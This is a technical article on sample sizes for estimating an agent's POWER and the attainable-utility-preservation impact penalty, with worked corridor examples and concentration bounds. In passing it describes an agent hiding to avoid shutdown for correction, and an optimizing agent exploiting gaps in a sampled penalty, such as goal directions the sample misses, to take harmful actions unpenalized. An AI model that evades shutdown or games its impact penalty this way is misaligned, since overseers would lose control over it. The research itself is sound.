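# How many sampled auxiliary rewards a power estimate needs to be reliable

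## What is being estimated, and what "reliable" can mean

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to collect as much reward as it can. Safety researchers often want to know how much an agent could do from its current situation, whatever its task, and they call this the agent's power. One way to measure power is to average how well the agent could do at many possible goals. There are infinitely many possible goals, so in practice researchers average over a sample and have to choose its size. The sampled goals are called auxiliary rewards because they are used only to measure what the agent could achieve, not to set its task.

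Similar averages are also used in training. Several experiments have penalized agents for changing their ability to pursue other goals, which gives the agents a reason to leave their surroundings roughly as they found them. The sample size then affects how the agents behave as well as what an observer measures.

### A robot in a corridor

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents a goal. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it.

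A robot is in a corridor between two rooms, A and B. At each step it can stay where it is, enter A or enter B, but once it enters a room it can never leave. The reward is 0.3 for each step in the corridor, 0.2 for each step in A and 0.8 for each step in B, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot does best by entering B at once. It then receives 0.3 for the current step and 0.8 for every later step. The weights on the later steps (0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on) add up to 9, so the total is 0.3 + 9 × 0.8 = 7.5.

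That total is the optimal value of the corridor for this reward function, written $V^*_R(s)$, which is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can collect from state $s$. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, also call it the attainable utility of $R$ at $s$. A Q-value, $Q^*_R(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ now and acts optimally afterwards. Entering B has a Q-value of 7.5, and entering A has a Q-value of 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.1. Standing still for one step and then entering B gives 0.3 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.05.

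### POWER

All of these numbers relate to a single goal. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explains power by asking what someone should do if they will have a goal later but don't yet know what it will be. It makes sense for them to gather money, contacts and knowledge, which help with almost any goal. A position is powerful if many different goals are easy to achieve from it.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a formula. They fix a goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, a probability distribution over reward functions with bounded rewards, and define

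$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. Without the two adjustments around $V^*$, the formula would be average optimal value. Turner and colleagues subtract the current state's reward, $R(s)$, because the agent receives it whatever it does next, so it doesn't reflect what the agent can bring about. They multiply by (1 − γ)/γ because the weights on all steps after the present one add up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ is 0.9, 99 when γ is 0.99, and grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The multiplication makes the weights sum to 1. The result is a weighted average of future rewards, on the same scale as the rewards themselves. For the robot's one goal it is (7.5 − 0.3)/9 = 0.8, the reward of the best place the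 robot can reach.

Suppose the goal distribution draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the corridor, the robot should settle in whichever of the three states has the highest reward, so its normalized value is the largest of three uniform draws. That value averages 3/4, so POWER in the corridor is 3/4. In a locked room there is only one draw, and POWER is 1/2. If somebody bricks up room A while the robot is still in the corridor, two options remain and POWER drops to 2/3. Turner and colleagues get the same 1/2 and 2/3 for states with one and two options in their own example.

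All these figures depend on the goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so an estimate of POWER is always for a particular $\mathcal{D}$. If every goal in $\mathcal{D}$ rewarded only being in room A, then room A would have the highest POWER of the three states, even though its door is locked.

### Why anyone has to sample

Outside toy cases, the average has no such shortcut. A distribution like the uniform one covers uncountably many reward functions, and different ones call for different behaviour. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, expresses the average exactly as a sum over ways of behaving, in which each term is an integral over the reward functions that make that behaviour optimal. But an agent with 5 actions and 20 states has 5²⁰ deterministic policies, about 95 trillion, and although many of them drop out of the sum, evaluating the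 rest would be impractical. Turner conjectures, but does not prove, that POWER can be computed efficiently.

The usual way round is a Monte Carlo estimate, which means replacing an average over a whole population by the average over a random sample from it. Draw $k$ reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_k$ independently from the goal distribution. For each one, solve the MDP with a standard algorithm such as value iteration, which refines a table of values until it settles. Then subtract the current reward, normalize, and average:

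$$\widehat{\text{POWER}}_k(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(V^*_{R_i}(s,\gamma) - R_i(s)\right).$$

In the corridor, four draws might have largest rewards of 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. The estimate is then their mean, 0.725, while the true value is 0.75. Another four draws would give a different estimate. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is neither too high nor too low on average, but a single estimate can still be far from the true value when $k$ is small.

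Each extra reward function means another MDP to solve, so the computation grows in proportion to $k$. Value iteration solves each MDP for every state at once, so the same $k$ solutions give a map of POWER over the whole environment. Harris shows such a map for a 3×3 grid, where the centre cell, which is at most two steps from any other, has more POWER than a corner, which can be four steps from the best cell. Gladstone AI has released POWERplay, a research tool mainly for estimating POWER in this sense.

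### The AUP penalty

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses the same ingredients to restrain an agent. The designer supplies a finite set of $k$ auxiliary reward functions. Whenever the agent considers an action, AUP compares the action's Q-value with the Q-value of doing nothing (the "no-op", written ∅) for each auxiliary reward. It then penalizes the agent for the differences.

There are two published versions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, add up the absolute differences and divide by a scaling term:

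$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Here $R$ is the agent's real task and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is divided by a scaling term because the size of a Q-value is partly arbitrary. Doubling every reward doubles every Q-value without changing what the agent should do, and the division cancels the doubling. (The designer may instead scale by the penalty of some mild action.) An action that ends the episode brings all the auxiliary Q-values to zero, which makes the two sums equal and the scaled penalty 1. In most of the small gridworlds of *Conservative Agency*, reaching the goal ended the episode and gave a reward of 1, so an agent with λ above 1 would lose more than it gained by finishing. Turner and colleagues report that such an agent never reached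 the goal.

The 2020 version drops the scaling and takes a plain average over the auxiliary set:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

The AUP penalty is the average before multiplication by λ. With the single auxiliary reward from the start of the example, the robot's penalty is |2.1 − 7.05| = 4.95 for entering A and |7.5 − 7.05| = 0.45 for entering B. AUP therefore penalizes even entering B, the action that best serves the auxiliary goal.

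Turner and colleagues penalize gains in auxiliary Q-values as well as losses, even though nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what its designers want. They defend this with the case of an agent that is about to be shut down for correction. If the agent hides, its auxiliary Q-values rise compared with being switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

The AUP penalty is an estimate when its auxiliary goals are sampled from a larger population. If a designer instead picks five goals by hand because those five matter, the penalty over them is exact by definition. *Conservative Agency* draws its goals at random, and in his dissertation Turner treats the penalty as a Monte Carlo estimate of the average absolute change over the whole goal distribution. With random goals, the 2019 version is a ratio of two estimates, because its scaling term depends on the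 same draws. A ratio of sample averages is generally slightly biased, even when each average is unbiased.

### Gains and losses that cancel

POWER and the AUP penalty sound as if they measured one thing. They part ways as soon as an action helps some goals and hurts others. Suppose that there are only two goals, equally likely, and that one action raises the attainable utility of the first by 1 and lowers that of the second by 1:

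| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of doing nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Q-value of acting | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Change | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Absolute change | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Average power is unchanged, but the AUP penalty is 1 (2/10, or 0.2, in the 2019 version). The two measures differ only in whether one averages before or after taking the absolute value. Turner proves that the average absolute change is always at least as large as the absolute change in the average.

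The gap remains when the whole goal distribution replaces a pair of goals. Suppose a conveyor belt carries the robot into room B unless it steps into room A first. Both rooms have a POWER of 1/2 under the uniform distribution, so the choice is neutral by that measure. But it matters for a typical goal, because the two rooms give different rewards. Two uniform draws differ by 1/3 on average, and this difference recurs at every later step, so with γ at 0.9 the average absolute change in value is 0.9 × 10 × 1/3 = 3.

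The two quantities need separate error analyses for the same reason. If a single goal is sampled from the table, the absolute change is 1 whichever goal comes up, so the estimate of the AUP penalty is exactly right with $k$ = 1. The estimate of the change in average power is either +1 or −1, and both are wrong. The quantities also differ in scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, POWER also lies between 0 and 1, while the unscaled AUP penalty can approach 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. An error of 0.5 would make an estimate of POWER useless but might hardly matter in the penalty.

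### What "how many?" can mean

A random sample can always be unrepresentative, so no finite $k$ makes an estimate certain. An estimate is usually called reliable if its error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where the tolerance ε is the largest acceptable error and the failure probability δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it. How small ε must be depends on the use. Often only the order matters, such as which of two actions leads to more POWER. The corridor has a POWER of 0.75 with room A open and about 0.67 with room A bricked up, so an error of 0.05 in each estimate could reverse their order.

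The standard leaves open where the error has to be small, and the question of how many rewards to sample splits accordingly.

**How many sampled rewards are needed for one state fixed in advance?** An analyst chooses a state, or a state and an action, before drawing any rewards, and needs a good estimate only there.

**How many rewards are enough for every state at once?** Anyone who maps POWER or searches the map for the most powerful state needs a uniform guarantee, which puts the limit ε on the largest error at any state. The same $k$ rewards are used for thousands or billions of states, and each state is another chance for a large error.

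**How many for the states that an optimizing agent picks?** Suppose the robot's only auxiliary reward function gives 0.8 for being in room B, and its task gives 0.5 for bricking up room A. Bricking up A loses no value under that auxiliary reward, since the best plan was to enter B anyway. Averaged over the uniform goal distribution, the loss would be 0.675, so with λ at 1 the penalty would outweigh the task reward. The robot goes ahead because its sample contains no goal that needs room A. For an analyst who had named this action in advance, the underestimate would be bad luck with the draw, but an agent that searches for ways to do its task with a low estimated penalty tends to favor actions whose loss the sample underestimates. A guarantee for one state fixed in advance does not cover a choice that depends on the sample.

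A uniform guarantee does cover that choice, whatever it turns out to be, but it may also require accuracy in places the agent would never go. A number of rewards that is ample for one of the three questions can be far too small for another.

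## Theory: the sampling error at one fixed state

At a state chosen in advance, the estimate of POWER is an average of $k$ independent numbers, one for each sampled reward function. This is the easiest of the three cases because estimating the error of such an average is a textbook problem.

The corridor makes a good test case once the number of rooms can vary. Suppose the robot has $n$ options, meaning places where it can settle for good (the corridor itself counts as one), with the same uniform goal distribution as before. Its normalized attainable utility is then the largest of $n$ uniform draws. The largest draw is below $x$ only when all $n$ draws are, which happens with probability $x^n$. The density is therefore $nx^{n-1}$, which gives a mean of $n/(n+1)$ and a mean square of $n/(n+2)$. The variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean:

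$$\frac{n}{n+2} - \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^2 = \frac{n}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

With three options, the mean is 3/4, as before, and the variance is 0.0375. The standard deviation, the typical distance between a single draw and the mean, is 0.19.

### The standard error

Write σ for the standard deviation of one draw. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of $k$ draws has variance $k\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $k$ divides its variance by $k^2$, which leaves $\sigma^2/k$. The typical error of the average, called the standard error, is the square root of that:

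$$\text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Four draws in the three-option corridor give a standard error of 0.097, so the earlier estimate of 0.725 was closer to the true value than most four-draw estimates would be. With a hundred draws the standard error falls to 0.019, and halving it always takes four times as many draws.

The reliability standard requires a limit on the probability of a large error, and a standard error describes only the typical size of an error. Chebyshev's inequality gives such a limit from the variance alone. The probability that the sample average is off by ε or more is at most $\sigma^2/(k\varepsilon^2)$. For the corridor with ε and δ both at 0.05, meeting the standard with this bound takes 300 draws. But the calculation requires σ, and an analyst who doesn't know the average attainable utility rarely knows the standard deviation.

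### Hoeffding's bound

The range of the draws is often easier to know. Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963; reprinted in his collected works, 1994) derives a limit that uses only that range. Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the short proof in full.

Suppose each draw $X_i$ has mean μ and lies in an interval of length $r$. Pick any positive number $t$. The average exceeds μ by at least ε exactly when $e^{t\sum(X_i-\mu)}$ is at least $e^{tk\varepsilon}$. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

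$$P\left(\bar X - \mu \ge \varepsilon\right) \;\le\; e^{-tk\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k} e^{t(X_i-\mu)}\right] \;=\; e^{-tk\varepsilon}\prod_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\left[e^{t(X_i-\mu)}\right] \;\le\; e^{-tk\varepsilon + kt^2r^2/8}.$$

The equality in the middle needs the draws to be independent. The last step uses Hoeffding's lemma, which limits each factor to $e^{t^2r^2/8}$ whatever the distribution looks like inside its interval. Setting $t = 4\varepsilon/r^2$ makes the right-hand side as small as possible, namely $e^{-2k\varepsilon^2/r^2}$. Underestimates obey the same limit, so the chance of a miss in either direction is at most twice that. Setting this equal to δ and solving for $k$ gives

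$$k = \frac{r^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For POWER with rewards between 0 and 1, $r = 1$. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.689/0.005, or 738 rewards after rounding up. Relaxing ε to 0.1 reduces the number to 185. The count is much less sensitive to δ than to ε. At ε = 0.05, lowering the failure probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000 only raises the count from 738 to 1,521.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the environment. A gridworld with nine cells and a game with billions of states both need 738 sampled rewards, although solving the game for each reward takes far more work. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) reports the same property in a related problem. Its method tests a trained policy on randomly sampled tasks and computes a performance guarantee for unseen tasks. The number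 of tasks needed depends on the required confidence, not on the dimension of the state or action space.

Hoeffding's bound is also pessimistic because it has to hold for the worst distribution on the interval. A quantity between 0 and 1 has the most variance, 1/4, when it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Attainable utility with three options has a variance of 0.0375, less than a sixth of that. If we use the central limit theorem to treat the error of an average as roughly normal, the corridor needs $(1.96\,\sigma/\varepsilon)^2$, or 58 draws, instead of 738.

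Can the analyst get some of this saving without knowing σ beforehand? Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proved a bound that uses the standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the sample itself. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) gives a two-sided version for draws between 0 and 1, in which the error is at most

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{k}} + \frac{7\ln(4/\delta)}{3(k-1)}$$

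with probability at least 1 − δ. If the sample's spread matches the true one, the corridor needs about 450 draws for ε = 0.05, which is a real saving, but about 180 for ε = 0.1, which hardly improves on Hoeffding's 185. The second term is to blame. It is the price of estimating the variance from the same data, and it remains even if every draw comes out identical. With 20 draws it is 0.54 on its own, more than half the scale. In the comparison in *Bounding Means of Discrete Distributions* (2021), the Maurer–Pontil bound only beat Hoeffding's above about 600 observations. So for auxiliary sets of a few dozen, it gives no useful guarantee.

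### Detecting one extra option

Many uses of POWER compare two states, and then the error that matters is the error in the difference. Suppose an action gives the robot one more option, taking it from $n$ to $n+1$. POWER rises by

$$\Delta = \frac{n+1}{n+2} - \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}.$$

A common rule of thumb counts a difference as detectable when it is at least two standard errors. If $v$ is the variance of the difference for a single draw (or pair of draws), the smallest detectable difference is $\Delta = 2\sqrt{v/k}$, so detecting a difference of $\Delta$ requires $k = 4v/\Delta^2$.

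For the step from one option to two, Δ is 1/6. If the analyst draws fresh rewards for each state, the two errors are independent and their variances add to give $v = 1/12 + 1/18 = 5/36$. The analyst then needs 4 × 5/36 × 36 = 20 rewards for each state.

The alternative is to use shared draws, evaluating both states with the same sampled rewards and subtracting their values for each goal. The new option adds the amount by which its reward exceeds the old option's, or zero if its reward is lower. The squared difference between two uniform draws averages 1/6, and the new option is better half the time, so the squared gain averages 1/12. Subtracting the squared mean gives $v = 1/12 - 1/36 = 1/18$, and the number of samples needed falls to 4 × 1/18 × 36 = 8.

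With ten options already available, one more is much harder to see. Now Δ is 1/132. Fresh draws have $v$ = 0.00689 + 0.00588 = 0.01276, which takes about 890 rewards per state. For shared draws, the general formula for the mean squared gain comes from averaging over the best old reward $m$:

$$\int_0^1 n m^{n-1}\,\frac{(1-m)^3}{3}\,dm = \frac{2}{(n+1)(n+2)(n+3)}.$$

At $n = 10$ this is 0.001166. Subtracting Δ² leaves 0.001108, and the count is 78.

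| Options before and after | Rise in POWER | Fresh draws per state | Shared draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1/6 | 20 | 8 |
| 2 → 3 | 1/12 | 54 | 16 |
| 10 → 11 | 1/132 | 890 | 78 |
| 100 → 101 | 1/10,302 | 80,812 | 797 |

The fresh-draw count grows roughly as $8n^2$ and the shared-draw count as $8n$. In the second row, the case of the bricked-up room, a few dozen draws can settle a comparison that would require hundreds under Hoeffding's bound.

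Shared draws usually take no extra computation, because the $k$ solutions used to map POWER already cover both states. The AUP penalty always uses shared draws, since it subtracts Q-values separately for each auxiliary reward.

Shared draws also can't reverse the order in this example. An extra option never lowers attainable utility for any goal, so the estimated gain is positive or zero. It is zero only if the new option is not the best for any sampled goal, which has probability $(n/(n+1))^k$. At ten options, 32 draws give a 95% chance of a positive estimate, but they are not enough to measure the gain well.

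Using the same goals for both states reduces the error in the difference only when the two states tend to have similar values for the same goal. In the conveyor-belt example, the rewards of the two rooms are independent, so sharing goals doesn't help. If goals that gave one room a high value tended to give the other a low one, sharing them would produce a larger error than drawing fresh goals for each room.

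### Reversible moves

Hoeffding's bound also works for comparisons, with $r$ as the range of the change rather than of attainable utility itself. That range can be much smaller. Turner and colleagues prove in the 2020 AUP paper that if the agent can certainly get from each of two states to the other within $m$ steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\left|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^m}{1-\gamma}$$

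for every reward function. The reason is that an agent in the worse state can walk to the better one and carry on from there. At worst it collects nothing during the walk and gets everything afterwards with a delay of $m$ steps.

Their experiments used a discount factor of 0.97. If the agent steps into a neighbouring cell and can step straight back, $m$ is 1 and the two values differ by at most 1. The Q-values in the penalty discount those values by one step, so the penalty for one goal lies between 0 and 0.97. An irreversible action could have a penalty of up to 0.97/0.03, or about 32. To estimate the average penalty to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's bound gives a sample size of 174 rewards for the reversible step, about 13,300 if undoing the action takes ten steps, and about 193,000 if nothing can undo it.

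The same argument limits how much POWER can differ between neighbouring states. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* shows that if two states can each be reached from the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.97, that limit is 0.03, so a map with errors of 0.05 could put any two such neighbours in the wrong order. The difference can be positive or negative, so its range is 0.06. By Hoeffding's bound, estimating it to within 0.01 takes 67 reward draws if both states share them, but almost 74,000 pairs if each state has its own.

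Reversibility helps least with actions that the agent can't undo, which are also the actions where an impact penalty matters most. For those actions $r$ stays large, so a small sample needs some other justification.

### When a handful is enough

The other justification is that the action might change attainable utility by about the same amount for most goals. What matters then is the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the mean change:

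$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sigma/\mu}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

If the spread is half the mean, an estimate from a single draw is typically off by 50%, and the average of 25 draws by 10%. The formula doesn't depend on the range, so it applies equally to irreversible actions.

Suppose the robot has ten options and an action destroys it, after which every goal gives zero reward. For each goal, the loss is the whole normalized attainable utility, which averages 0.909 with a standard deviation of 0.083, so one sampled goal estimates the average loss with a typical error of 9%. In the same environment and with the same goal distribution, an action that adds the eleventh option from the table produces an average gain of 0.0076 with a standard deviation of 0.033. The standard deviation is more than four times the mean because the new option makes no difference for ten goals out of eleven. Reaching a relative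 error of 10% would therefore take about 1,900 shared draws.

The case for small auxiliary sets therefore rests on an empirical claim about which actions an agent has available. *Conservative Agency* asks whether the optimal values of a wide range of reward functions are correlated, so that protecting some of them protects the rest. Turner and colleagues later wrote that they suspected a heavy correlation. This would explain how one auxiliary reward could be enough, and it is consistent with about five having been enough in a small gridworld. Such a correlation is plausible for breaking equipment, running out of energy or being switched off, which hurt almost any plan. It is much less plausible for side effects that matter to a few specialized goals, and the definition of an MDP doesn't guarantee it.

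### Losses that affect few goals

Suppose an action ruins 1% of goals and leaves the other 99% untouched. A sample of $k$ goals contains none of the affected ones with probability $0.99^k$. For a 95% chance of including at least one, this has to fall to 0.05:

$$k \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.07,$$

so the sample needs 299 goals. For small shares $p$ the count is close to $3/p$, which makes it about 3,000 for a loss that affects one goal in a thousand. Five sampled goals have a 5% chance of including one from the affected 1%, and 25 have a 22% chance.

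An accurate estimate of the average loss can still fail to reveal a large loss for a few goals. If the affected 1% of goals lose everything, a normalized loss of 1, the average loss is 0.01, so an estimate of zero is well within a tolerance of 0.05. A sample of 185 goals, which is enough to estimate POWER to within 0.1 by Hoeffding's bound, still has a 16% chance of containing no affected goal.

Measuring the damage also takes far more draws than including one affected goal. The relative spread of a loss that occurs with probability $p$ is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, or about 10 for 1%, so a 10% relative error takes 9,900 draws. When 3 of 299 goals register a total loss, the average loss is only 0.01, and a penalty based on that average may be too small to have an effect. To find rare losses, an analyst would do better to inspect the changes goal by goal or count how many goals lose more than some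 threshold.

Schnitzer and colleagues bound a quantity of this kind, the share of tasks on which a policy falls short of a chosen standard. If they knew the policy's exact performance on each sampled task, the calculation would be essentially the one above in reverse. Sampling 299 tasks without a failure would support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails on at most 1% of tasks. But they estimate performance on each task from repeated runs, so they widen the bound to allow for errors in those estimates as well.

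### Heavy tails and correlated goals

All the counts so far assume independent draws, and Hoeffding's also assumes a modest range. A heavy-tailed goal distribution, in which rare goals have very large stakes, breaks the second assumption. Suppose an action changes attainable utility by 1 for 999 goals out of every 1,000 and by 1,000 for the last. The average change is 1.999, and half of it comes from one goal in a thousand. About 90% of samples of 100 goals miss that goal, so their average is exactly 1 and their standard deviation is zero, which makes a small sample look sufficient. Hoeffding's bound remains valid, but with a range of 999 it requires nearly a million times as many draws as with a range of 1.

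If the stakes have no upper limit, Hoeffding's bound doesn't apply. Chebyshev's inequality still works when the variance is finite, but the number of draws it requires grows as 1/δ instead of ln(2/δ). If the variance is infinite, the square-root law fails too. For example, if the probability of a stake larger than $x$ falls off as $x^{-1.5}$, halving the typical error takes eight times as many draws instead of four. Rescaling every goal to run from 0 to 1 removes the tail, but it also changes what is being estimated, because a goal with enormous stakes then counts no more than any other.

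Correlation between rewards within each goal is less harmful. For example, nearby places may tend to have similar rewards. The formulas still hold, with a different σ, as long as the sampled reward functions are independent of one another. Suppose the robot's ten options fall into two groups of five, and every goal gives all members of a group the same reward. The robot then effectively has two options, and the variance rises from 0.0069 to 0.056. Estimating POWER with the same standard error therefore takes about eight times as many draws, although Hoeffding's count stays the same. Detecting an eleventh option that belongs to neither group takes 16 shared draws instead of 78. An eleventh option that belongs to an existing group adds no POWER.

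Correlation between the sampled reward functions does more damage, because the proof of Hoeffding's bound relies on their independence. If the values from any two draws have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\bigl(1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr),$$

which never falls below ρσ² however large $k$ becomes. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred draws are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of draws is worth more than ten. Seldin warns that the average of dependent draws may never approach the true mean. (Drawing from a finite list of goals without repeats also makes the draws dependent, but harmlessly, and Hoeffding's bound still holds.)

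Draws of this kind are easy to produce by accident. Running the same task a thousand times gives a better estimate for that task, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that the runs don't count as a thousand draws from the task distribution. Auxiliary rewards that share a component have the same problem. In SafeLife, a suite of game environments, Turner and colleagues built auxiliary rewards from the output of an encoder, a neural network that compresses the game screen into a few numbers. By default, the encoder outputs a single number. Eight auxiliary rewards built from that number are the same goal up to a scale factor, so using all eight may average out some of the error in the learned Q-values, but they count as only one sampled goal.

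## Theory: accuracy at every state, and the role of feature dimension

The 738 sampled rewards from Hoeffding's bound are enough to estimate POWER reliably at one state chosen beforehand. A guarantee that covers every state at once needs more samples, because it must also hold at the state with the largest error.

### The union bound

For values between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's bound limits the chance of an error of ε or more at any one state to $2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With $N$ states, therefore,

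$$P\left(\max_s \left|\widehat{\text{POWER}}_k(s) - \text{POWER}(s)\right| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2N e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of rewards needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states. With ε = δ = 0.05, a billion states need about 4,900 rewards, less than seven times the count for a single state. The errors at different states are correlated because they come from the same sampled rewards, but the union bound holds regardless.

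A room with 1,000 on–off switches has $2^{1000}$ states, a number with 302 digits, and the formula gives about 139,000 rewards for it. Each extra switch doubles the number of states and adds $\ln 2/(2\varepsilon^2)$, or about 139 rewards, so the number of rewards needed grows linearly with the number of binary features.

For the AUP penalty, $N$ counts state-action pairs, and the formula is multiplied by $r^2$, where $r$ is the range of the penalty. At a discount factor of 0.97, estimating the penalty for one irreversible action with an error of at most 0.1 takes about 193,000 rewards. Achieving the same accuracy for a billion pairs takes about 1.3 million.

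The union bound also covers an agent that chooses its state after seeing the sample, because with probability at least 1 − δ all $N$ estimates are within ε of their true values at once. In that case, if the agent goes to the state with the highest estimated POWER, that state's true POWER is within 2ε of the maximum. But $N$ has to count every state the agent could bring about. If an analyst counts only a thousand familiar states and sets $N$ = 1,000, the bound gives no guarantee for a new state that the agent creates.

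An example shows that the linear growth can be real, not just the result of a crude bound. Suppose that each goal gives a reward of 1 while one particular switch is on and 0 otherwise, that the 1,000 such goals are equally likely, and that the switches eventually jam. POWER in a jammed state is the fraction of switches that are on. For a given sample, the estimate is worst in the state where the switches drawn more often than average are on and the others are off. With 64,000 draws, each switch comes up about 64 times, give or take 8, and the surpluses add up to about 5% of the sample, so the estimate at that state is about 0.05 too high. Keeping the error to about 0.05 at every state therefore takes about 64,000 rewards in this world, and the union bound overstates that number by a factor of only about two. Doubling the number of switches would roughly double both the number of rewards needed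 and the union bound's figure.

### Power as the width of a set

We can see geometrically where the number of features matters. Turner and colleagues describe a policy by its visit distribution, which lists the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in each state. The policy's value is the inner product of this list and the list of rewards, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Attainable utility is the largest inner product any policy achieves.

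Starting in the corridor with γ = 0.9, entering B and staying there gives a visit distribution of 1 for the corridor, 0 for A and 9 for B. The definition of POWER removes the current step and divides by 9, which gives (0, 0, 1). Entering A instead gives (0, 1, 0), and staying in the corridor gives (1, 0, 0). These three points are the corners of a triangle. Bricking up room A removes one corner and leaves a line segment.

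Often a goal needs far fewer numbers than one per state. Suppose every reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the state, such as the number of parcels delivered or the battery level. If φ(s) is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights, the reward is $\varphi(s)\cdot w$, and $d$ is the feature dimension. Each policy then has a list of $d$ feature totals, the discounted amount of each feature that it collects. Writing Ψ(s) for the set of totals the agent can reach from $s$,

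$$V^*_w(s) = \max_{\psi\in\Psi(s)} \psi\cdot w.$$

In this picture, a goal is a direction, and attainable utility measures how far the set extends in that direction. The width of the set in a given direction is the distance between the two parallel planes that just enclose it. *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012) defines mean width as the average over all directions. Reversing all of a goal's weights gives the opposite direction, so the attainable utilities of a goal and its opposite add up to the width. If each goal and its opposite are equally likely, average attainable utility is therefore half the average width.

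The corridor's rewards run from 0 to 1, and subtracting 1/2 from each makes that range symmetric around 0, so every possible reward has an opposite. The triangle's width for a given goal is the highest of the three rewards minus the lowest, which averages 1/2 for three uniform draws. Half of that average is 1/4, and adding back the 1/2 gives the familiar POWER of 3/4. With room A bricked up, the average width is 1/3 and POWER is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. In a locked room, the set is a single point, so its width is 0 and POWER is 1/2.

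Mean width doesn't change when the set shifts, so if opposite goals are equally likely, rewards that the agent collects regardless of its actions add nothing to its average power. Filling in the set between its corners doesn't change mean width either, so tossing a coin between two plans gives the agent no extra power. *Continuous and Random Vapnik-Chervonenkis Classes* (2008) also lists additivity as a property of mean width. If a robot runs two machines that don't interfere with each other, its average attainable utility is the sum of the averages for each machine.

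### One state in many dimensions

Now suppose the weights are independent draws from the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let ρ be the radius of the set, meaning the length of the longest list of feature totals the agent can reach. Moving the weights by a small distance changes the largest inner product by at most ρ times that distance. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality turns this limit on sensitivity into a limit on variance:

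$$\text{Var}\left(V^*_w(s)\right) \le \rho^2.$$

The number of features, $d$, doesn't appear in this result. A related inequality limits the chance of a large error and gives a sample size of $2\rho^2\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't contain $d$ either.

When an agent can reach every list of totals of length at most 1, its set is a ball, and the best list for each goal points in the same direction as the goal's weights. The attainable utility is then the length of the weight vector. With 10,000 features, that length averages about 100 with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so one sampled goal gives average attainable utility to within about 1%. With one feature, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so a single goal is typically off by three quarters of the true value.

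The radius can grow with the number of features, which raises the limit on the variance. If the agent can set each of $d$ totals independently to any value between −1 and 1, the radius is √d. But average attainable utility grows in proportion to $d$, so the relative error still shrinks as $d$ increases.

A high feature dimension is no reason to sample more goals when estimating power at one fixed state. Dimension matters for a guarantee that holds at every state, because each state has its own set of reachable totals, and those sets can differ in more ways in higher dimensions. When there are fewer sampled goals than features, some directions are orthogonal to every sampled goal. A set's width in such a direction doesn't affect the estimate, and an agent that optimizes against the sample could exploit this.

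### Knowing the value of every goal

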